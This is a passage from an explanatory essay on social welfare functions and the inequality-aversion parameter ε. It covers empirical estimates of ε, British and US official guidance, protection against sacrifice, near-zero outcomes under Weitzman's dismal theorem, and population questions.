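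7. Multiplying all incomes by the same number does not change the ranking.

The first five axioms lead to a formula with one parameter, θ, for aversion to unequal opportunity. If U is the average utility within a type and q is its share of the population, then for θ above zero

welfare = −(1/θ) × log(q₁ × exp(−θU₁) + q₂ × exp(−θU₂) + …)

At θ = 0, welfare is average utility. The last two axioms are standard, and once they are added, any θ above zero requires utility to be the logarithm of income. This is because the formula depends on the absolute utility gaps between types, just as the Kolm–Pollak EDE depends on the absolute gaps between incomes. Multiplying all incomes by ten must leave the utility gaps unchanged, or the ranking could change, and only the logarithm meets this condition. Further axioms extend the formula to any number of types of any size.

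In income terms, the planner takes the geometric mean within each type and then applies Atkinson's EDE to those means with ε = 1 + θ. If Ann and Bob each count as a type and θ is 1, the three lotteries are worth 20, 20 and 16. These are the ex ante values found above for people with log utility and a planner whose ε is 2. The formula ranks lottery 1 above lottery 3, which Diamond would approve of. But it does not depend on whether Ann and Bob win together or separately, so it cannot distinguish lottery 1 from lottery 2.

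Averaging log utility over the whole population is the case θ = 0, in which the axioms also allow power functions, so the theorem does not support that rule. The axioms require the logarithm only for planners who reject the plain average, and these planners' aversion to inequality between types is always above 1.

The theorem also depends heavily on the fifth axiom. A planner could average square-root utility within each type, convert the result into an EDE, and take the geometric mean of those EDEs across types. This planner is averse to unequal opportunity and satisfies every axiom except the fifth, but does not use log utility of income. Wienand and colleagues also prove a version that weakens the fifth axiom and drops the last two, in which the utility function can take almost any form. The seventh axiom rules out judging inequality by absolute gaps. Since all the axioms concern the planner's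 judgements, the theorem is not evidence that people's well-being rises with the logarithm of their income.

It also leaves θ open, and the choice of θ can change how real groups rank. Wienand and colleagues apply the formula to Americans born between the 1940s and the 1980s, using parents' income to define the types. Among people born in the 1950s, 10% more parental income was associated with about 2.6% more income of their own. For those born in the 1960s, the figure was about 3.8%. The two groups had almost the same average log income. The 1960s group ranks higher at low values of θ, and the 1950s group does at higher values.

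## Whether one is the right degree of inequality aversion

A planner may choose an ε of 1 because further income adds less and less to people's well-being, because gains matter more for people who are worse off, or for both reasons. Published estimates of ε differ in which of these they capture:

| Evidence | Estimate of ε | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance purchases, Britain | 2.19 | Aversion to risk in one's own life |
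| Saving, Britain | 1.58 | Aversion to uneven consumption over one's own life |
| Life satisfaction, Britain | 1.32 | How fast well-being flattens as income rises |
| Income tax, Britain | 1.52 | The utility of income, if taxes aim at equal sacrifice |
| Taxes and benefits, 18 countries | Below 1 to 3 | Utility and priority together, as governments judge them |
| Survey questions about transfers | 0.1 to 0.5 | Utility and priority together, as the public judges them |
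| Survey choices between societies | 1 to over 3 | Utility and priority together, as the public judges them |

### Evidence from people's own lives

Ben Groom and David Maddison estimated ε from insurance, saving and income tax. At a given price, someone with a higher ε insures a larger share of their wealth, because a big loss reduces their utility more. They also dislike uneven consumption more, so a rise in interest rates makes them postpone less spending. Groom and Maddison estimate that a one-point rise in the real interest rate makes British consumption grow about 0.63 percentage points faster, and ε is one divided by that figure, or about 1.6.

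Both methods show how people make choices for themselves. *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a 2026 report to the British Treasury by Mark Freeman and Groom, counts them as indirect evidence for a planner. Insurance purchases also depend on how much cash people have and how the contracts work, and saving depends on whether people can borrow. *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* (Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan, 2017) goes further and calls it inappropriate to use risk aversion to measure inequality aversion.

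Studies of life satisfaction come closer to the factual question. Richard Layard and colleagues compared people's incomes with their answers on a satisfaction scale and measured how quickly the benefit of extra income fades. Their estimate from a large British survey is 1.32, with a margin of error that includes 1. The estimate depends on people using the scale in similar ways, and on a step from 4 to 5 meaning as much as a step from 7 to 8. If those conditions hold, it supports something close to the logarithm without giving the poor any ethical priority.

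### What taxes reveal

The estimate from income tax assumes that the government wants every taxpayer to lose the same amount of utility. With a power or log utility function, this gives

ε = log(1 − marginal tax rate) ÷ log(1 − average tax rate)

A taxpayer who pays 21% of their income, and 30% on the last pound, implies an ε of about 1.5.

Under log utility, equal sacrifice means that everyone pays the same percentage of their income in tax. Estimating ε from any tax whose marginal rate is above its average rate therefore gives a value above 1. This method assumes that equal sacrifice explains all of the tax's progressivity. But governments also tax progressively to reduce inequality, and a planner with an ε of 0.5 could support a progressive tax for that reason.

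Olivier Bargain and colleagues dropped that assumption and asked what ε would make existing taxes and benefits the best available, given how people's work responds to them. Gaspar and colleagues report that the answer was around 1 for Britain, below 1 for the United States and most of southern Europe, and between 1 and 3 for Belgium and Scandinavia. The same country's taxes can therefore imply an ε of 1 or 1.5, depending on what the researcher thinks taxes are for.

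Groom and Maddison combined their own estimates with the one from life satisfaction and got 1.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61. That interval excludes 1, but it covers only statistical error and depends on the assumption that insurance, saving, taxes and life satisfaction all reveal the same number.

### Asking people directly

Researchers can survey people about their ethical judgements instead of inferring them. Arthur Okun, who made the leaky bucket famous in 1975, imagined taxing a family on $45,000 by $4,000 to help four families on $5,000. He would have accepted losing up to 60% of the money in the transfer, which would leave $400 for each poor family. This implies an ε of about 0.43.

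Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo put similar questions to 3,000 Finnish adults. Fewer than 30% supported a transfer from the richest tenth to the poorest tenth if half the money would be lost, which suggests a median ε below 0.5. More than 20% of those asked supported it even with a loss of 98.5%, which requires an ε of about 3. When the same sample chose between whole societies, most chose the least unequal one, and the median ε was 3 or above. I doubt that these people had a single ε in mind.

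The description of a transfer can also change its appeal. Suppose a person with 20 gives up a third of their income so that a person with 10 can gain a third. Both end up with 13.3, and half the money has disappeared. People who think in percentages may find this fair, but a log planner should reject it, because the EDE falls from 14.1 to 13.3. As *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* explains, a planner who accepts all such proportional transfers needs an ε of at least 2. The same ε of 2 means accepting a 75% loss on a small transfer to someone half as rich, which sounds far more extreme.

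### The British public's welfare function

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 British adults about life satisfaction instead of income. The survey set the value of raising someone from 2 to 3 on the 0–10 scale at 100. Respondents then used sliders to rate each higher step from 0 to 100. The median ratings were:

| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
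|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

Layard and Oparina fitted Atkinson's power function to the answers and found an aversion of 0.48 to inequality in life satisfaction. This figure measures only ethical priority, or how much more a given gain in well-being matters for someone with less well-being. It doesn't measure how much well-being a pound buys, so it is no evidence that ε for income should be 0.48 instead of 1.

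To get an ε for income, a planner has to combine the two. Suppose that life satisfaction rises by b × log(income), and that the planner's aversion to inequality in satisfaction is α. The social value of an extra pound then falls with income at the rate

ε = 1 + α × b ÷ life satisfaction

If b is 0.5, doubling someone's income raises their satisfaction by about 0.35 points. For a person at 7 on the scale, an α of 0.48 gives an ε of 1.03. The public's priority for the less satisfied barely changes the weights on income, because income affects satisfaction so little. That priority matters more for policies on mental illness or loneliness, which can change people's satisfaction by several points.

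The 0.48 is uncertain. A fifth of respondents said that the questions made no sense at all, and their answers implied an α of about −0.1, while the answers of those who found them completely clear implied 0.61. The 2025 study that compared aversion to risk and inequality used gambles over life satisfaction and found a much stronger priority for the worse off. If raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, a rise from 8 to 10 is worth between 2 and 13 on its results, compared with over 50 on Layard and Oparina's.

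### Values in official guidance

In February 2026 the British government was using two values of ε at once. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) set it at 1 for comparing consumption in different years. For comparing people, the Green Book of the same month used 1.3:

welfare weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

A pound for a group on half the median income counts as £2.46 under this formula, but would count as £2 if ε were 1. HM Treasury requires officials to show the unweighted figures too.

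In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended 1.25 for both purposes and considered anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible. They chose a lower value than Groom's pooled estimate of 1.53 because several of its inputs describe private behaviour. The median recommendation was 1 in an earlier survey of economists, 1.25 among philosophers and 1.4 among the academic experts surveyed for the review. In 2017, Emmerling and colleagues, including Groom, called logarithmic utility defensible and expected the Treasury to keep it.

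HM Treasury changed its approach to discounting on 28 October 2026. The headline discount rate fell from 3.5% to 3%, as the review had recommended for the first 30 years (University of York, 2026). That rate depends on more than ε. Freeman and Groom's formula gives 1.875% before any allowance for a project's risk, and would have given 1.5% with an ε of 1. They rounded the 1.875% up to 2% after looking at bond yields and other evidence, then added 1 percentage point for risk.

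In the United States, a 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the federal guidance on analysing regulations, let agencies weight benefits by income with an ε of 1.4. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) lists these weights among the revision's new options. The Office of Management and Budget rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, as *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records. The 2003 version asks agencies to describe who gains and loses separately from the total, so the total has an ε of 0.

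### How much the choice matters

The switch from P to Q at an ε of about 0.89, just below the logarithmic case, assumes that the two futures are equally likely. This table shows Q's lead in that case, and how likely the poor future would have to be for Q to be the better policy:

| ε | Q's EDE compared with P's | Q is better if the chance of the poor future is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.0% | 91% |
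| 0.5 | −8.0% | 73% |
| 1 | +2.8% | 43% |
| 1.25 | +9.3% | 28% |
| 1.5 | +14.9% | 17% |
| 2 | +21.6% | 5% |

With even odds, Q ranks above P for every ε in Freeman and Groom's range of 1 to 1.5. If the poor future has a 30% chance, P ranks higher at an ε of 1 and Q ranks higher at 1.25, so the review's modest change would reverse the decision.

Gaspar and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for 139 countries in 2015. They counted how many fell two or more places when they ranked countries by EDE instead of mean income. There were 18 at an ε of 0.2, 35 at 0.5, 69 at 1.5 and 71 at 2. These are some of the EDEs, in dollars adjusted for differences in prices:

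| | Mean income | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24,128 | 20,880 | 14,404 | 7,985 |
| Sweden | 18,495 | 17,470 | 15,478 | 14,102 |
| United Kingdom | 18,176 | 16,373 | 13,141 | 10,623 |
| South Africa | 4,366 | 2,848 | 1,323 | 931 |
| Albania | 2,835 | 2,646 | 2,305 | 2,151 |
| Kyrgyz Republic | 1,994 | 1,876 | 1,659 | 1,561 |

Interpolating between the columns suggests that at an ε of 1 the United States would still be ahead of Sweden, and South Africa would already be behind Albania but not the Kyrgyz Republic. Most of these reversals involve countries with fairly similar mean incomes. Even at an ε of 2, differences in mean income explain most of the variation in EDEs, and growth in mean income explains most of their change between 2003 and 2015.

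The American EDE falls by nearly half as ε rises from 1.5 to 2, a far steeper drop than South Africa's. A small number of incomes close to zero in the American survey would have this effect, and I doubt that they describe how anyone actually lived.

### How much one person may lose

*Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, by Marc Fleurbaey and Eduardo Zambrano, offers an ethical test of ε. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an income of 100, and Bob's can rise without limit if Ann's falls. How far may Ann's income fall before the change makes things worse overall?

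If ε is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even an infinite income for Bob adds only a limited amount. Setting Bob's utility at that ceiling and keeping the total constant gives

Ann's lowest level = 2^(−1/(ε − 1)) × starting level

If two people gain at Ann's expense instead of one, the 2 becomes a 3. The limits are then:

| ε | One person gains | Two people gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 6 | 1 |
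| 1.5 | 25 | 11 |
| 2 | 50 | 33 |
| 3 | 71 | 58 |

Under log utility, Ann's income may fall to any positive level if Bob's rises enough to keep the product of the two incomes constant. If both start at 100, hers may fall to 1 when his rises to 10,000, and to 0.01 when his rises to a million. No finite gain for Bob justifies reducing her income to zero. At an ε of 0.5, however, Ann may lose her whole income once Bob's reaches 400.

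Fleurbaey and Zambrano find such sacrifices hard to defend and conclude that ε must be above 1. The argument is strong, but it gives little support to the values that governments use. An ε of 1.25 protects only 6% of Ann's income, so anyone persuaded by the example should probably want an ε of 2 or more. The protection also weakens as more people gain. At an ε of 2, Ann's income could fall to 1 if 99 others gained without limit. Fleurbaey and Zambrano acknowledge that their question leads people to choose high values, just as questions about leaky buckets seem to lead them to choose low ones.

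They would also like poorer people to keep a larger share of their income than richer people, which no member of Atkinson's family can ensure. The functions they propose for this start from a minimum protected income, and so are not scale invariant. The Kolm–Pollak EDE does the reverse of what they want, because it lets everyone lose the same sum. If κ is 0.01, that sum is about 69, so anyone with less could lose everything.

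### Outcomes close to zero

A high ε protects people from sacrifice, but it also makes very low outcomes dominate the evaluation. Take a gamble with a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of something much worse:

| Bad outcome | EDE at ε = 1 | EDE at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 93.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.001 | 89.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any chance of a zero outcome makes the EDE zero, but the logarithm falls towards minus infinity very slowly. A planner with log utility would prefer this gamble to a certain 20 unless the bad outcome were below about 10⁻⁶⁸. The EDE therefore drops from 20 to zero as the bad outcome goes from about 10⁻⁶⁸ to zero, a difference no one could detect. With ε = 2, the planner would prefer the certain 20 if the bad outcome were below about 0.25.

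### Weitzman's argument

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that outcomes near zero can cause trouble even when zero itself is impossible. He was writing about climate change, where scientists cannot rule out extreme warming and have too little experience to know how unlikely it is. This gives the distribution of future consumption a fat tail, in which very bad outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that, with power or log utility, the expected value of an extra unit of guaranteed future consumption can then be infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost everything today to secure that unit.

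For example, suppose consumption is 50 with probability 1/2, 25 with probability 1/4, 12.5 with probability 1/8 and so on, with both numbers halving each time. Under log utility, an extra unit is worth one divided by consumption, so each possible future adds 0.01 to the expected value of an extra unit. Since the series never ends, that expected value is infinite.

Yet the EDE of this gamble under log utility is 25, and guaranteeing one extra unit in every future raises it only to about 27. The value is infinite only for the first, vanishingly small part of that unit, and each further part is worth less, so a log planner would make only a limited sacrifice to obtain the whole unit. When ε is 2, the gamble's EDE is zero, although consumption is positive in every future, and the extra unit raises the EDE to 16. Weitzman's result is thus much more damaging for the high values of ε that the sacrifice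 test supports.

Freeman and Groom model catastrophes as rare disasters that destroy only part of consumption. They lower the risk-free discount rate by half a percentage point because people in a ruined economy would value extra consumption highly. For projects that bring the most benefit in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics, they recommend a rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, which makes a benefit in 30 years worth about 55% more today.

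### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to count any outcome below a floor as equal to the floor, as Kraay and colleagues do at $0.25 a day. Gains and losses below the floor then don't count. The floor also breaks scale invariance. Suppose the gamble's bad outcome is zero and the floor is 1. Under log utility, the gamble's EDE is then 95.5, so it beats a certain 94. If all outcomes are ten times as high and the floor stays at 1, the gamble's EDE is 933, so it loses to a certain 940. A floor that rises with average income would avoid this reversal, but the value of a poor person's income would then depend on what other people earn.

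A planner could instead choose a utility function with a lower bound, such as log(x + a), where a is a fixed amount. Its effective ε is x ÷ (x + a), which is close to zero for the poorest people and approaches 1 for the rich, so it gives the least priority to the worse off where incomes are lowest. It also affects ordinary choices, since any a above 3.3 makes P better than Q. In Atkinson's family, utility has only a lower bound if ε is below 1, only an upper bound if ε is above 1, and neither if it is logarithmic. A planner who wants both bounds must therefore give up scale invariance.

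Weitzman himself suggested putting a finite value on survival. Nobody lives on zero consumption, so the planner can treat it as death and ask how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Suppose that people on 40,000 a year value a year of life at three times their annual consumption. Under log utility, death is then as bad as living on 40,000 ÷ e³, or about 2,000 a year. This keeps the bad outcome finite and connects it to evidence, but it implies that any life on less than 2,000 a year is worse than death. It also ties death to a fixed amount of money. If everyone became ten times as rich and death still counted as 2,000, a year of life would be worth 5.3 times annual consumption instead of three times. Weitzman accepted that the value of civilisation as a whole, which his argument requires, is very hard to estimate.

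Extinction raises a different problem, because it leaves nobody to have a consumption of zero. Planners often handle it by adding the yearly risk to the utility discount rate. The *Technical Annexes* calculate that a risk of 0.1% a year, as in the Stern Review, means a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, and that 1% a year means 63%. Adding the risk this way is harmless if no policy affects it. If a policy does affect it, the result depends on the level of consumption at which utility is zero. That level has no effect on choices between policies under which the same people exist.

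### When policies change how many people live

The EDE is an average per person, so it doesn't measure how many people there are. Suppose one policy results in ten people with 30 each, and another results in the same ten people plus five more, all with 30 each. The EDE is 30 under both policies, whatever the value of ε, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Adding up log utility instead of averaging it does not settle the matter. If utility is zero at a consumption of 10, the five extra people add 5.5 to the total, and if it is zero at 40, they subtract 1.4. The planner has to decide what level of consumption makes a life worth adding, and neither ε nor the evidence about it determines that level. The Green Book's welfare function is also an average per person, and the *Technical Annexes* note that the guidance does not yet cover population ethics.
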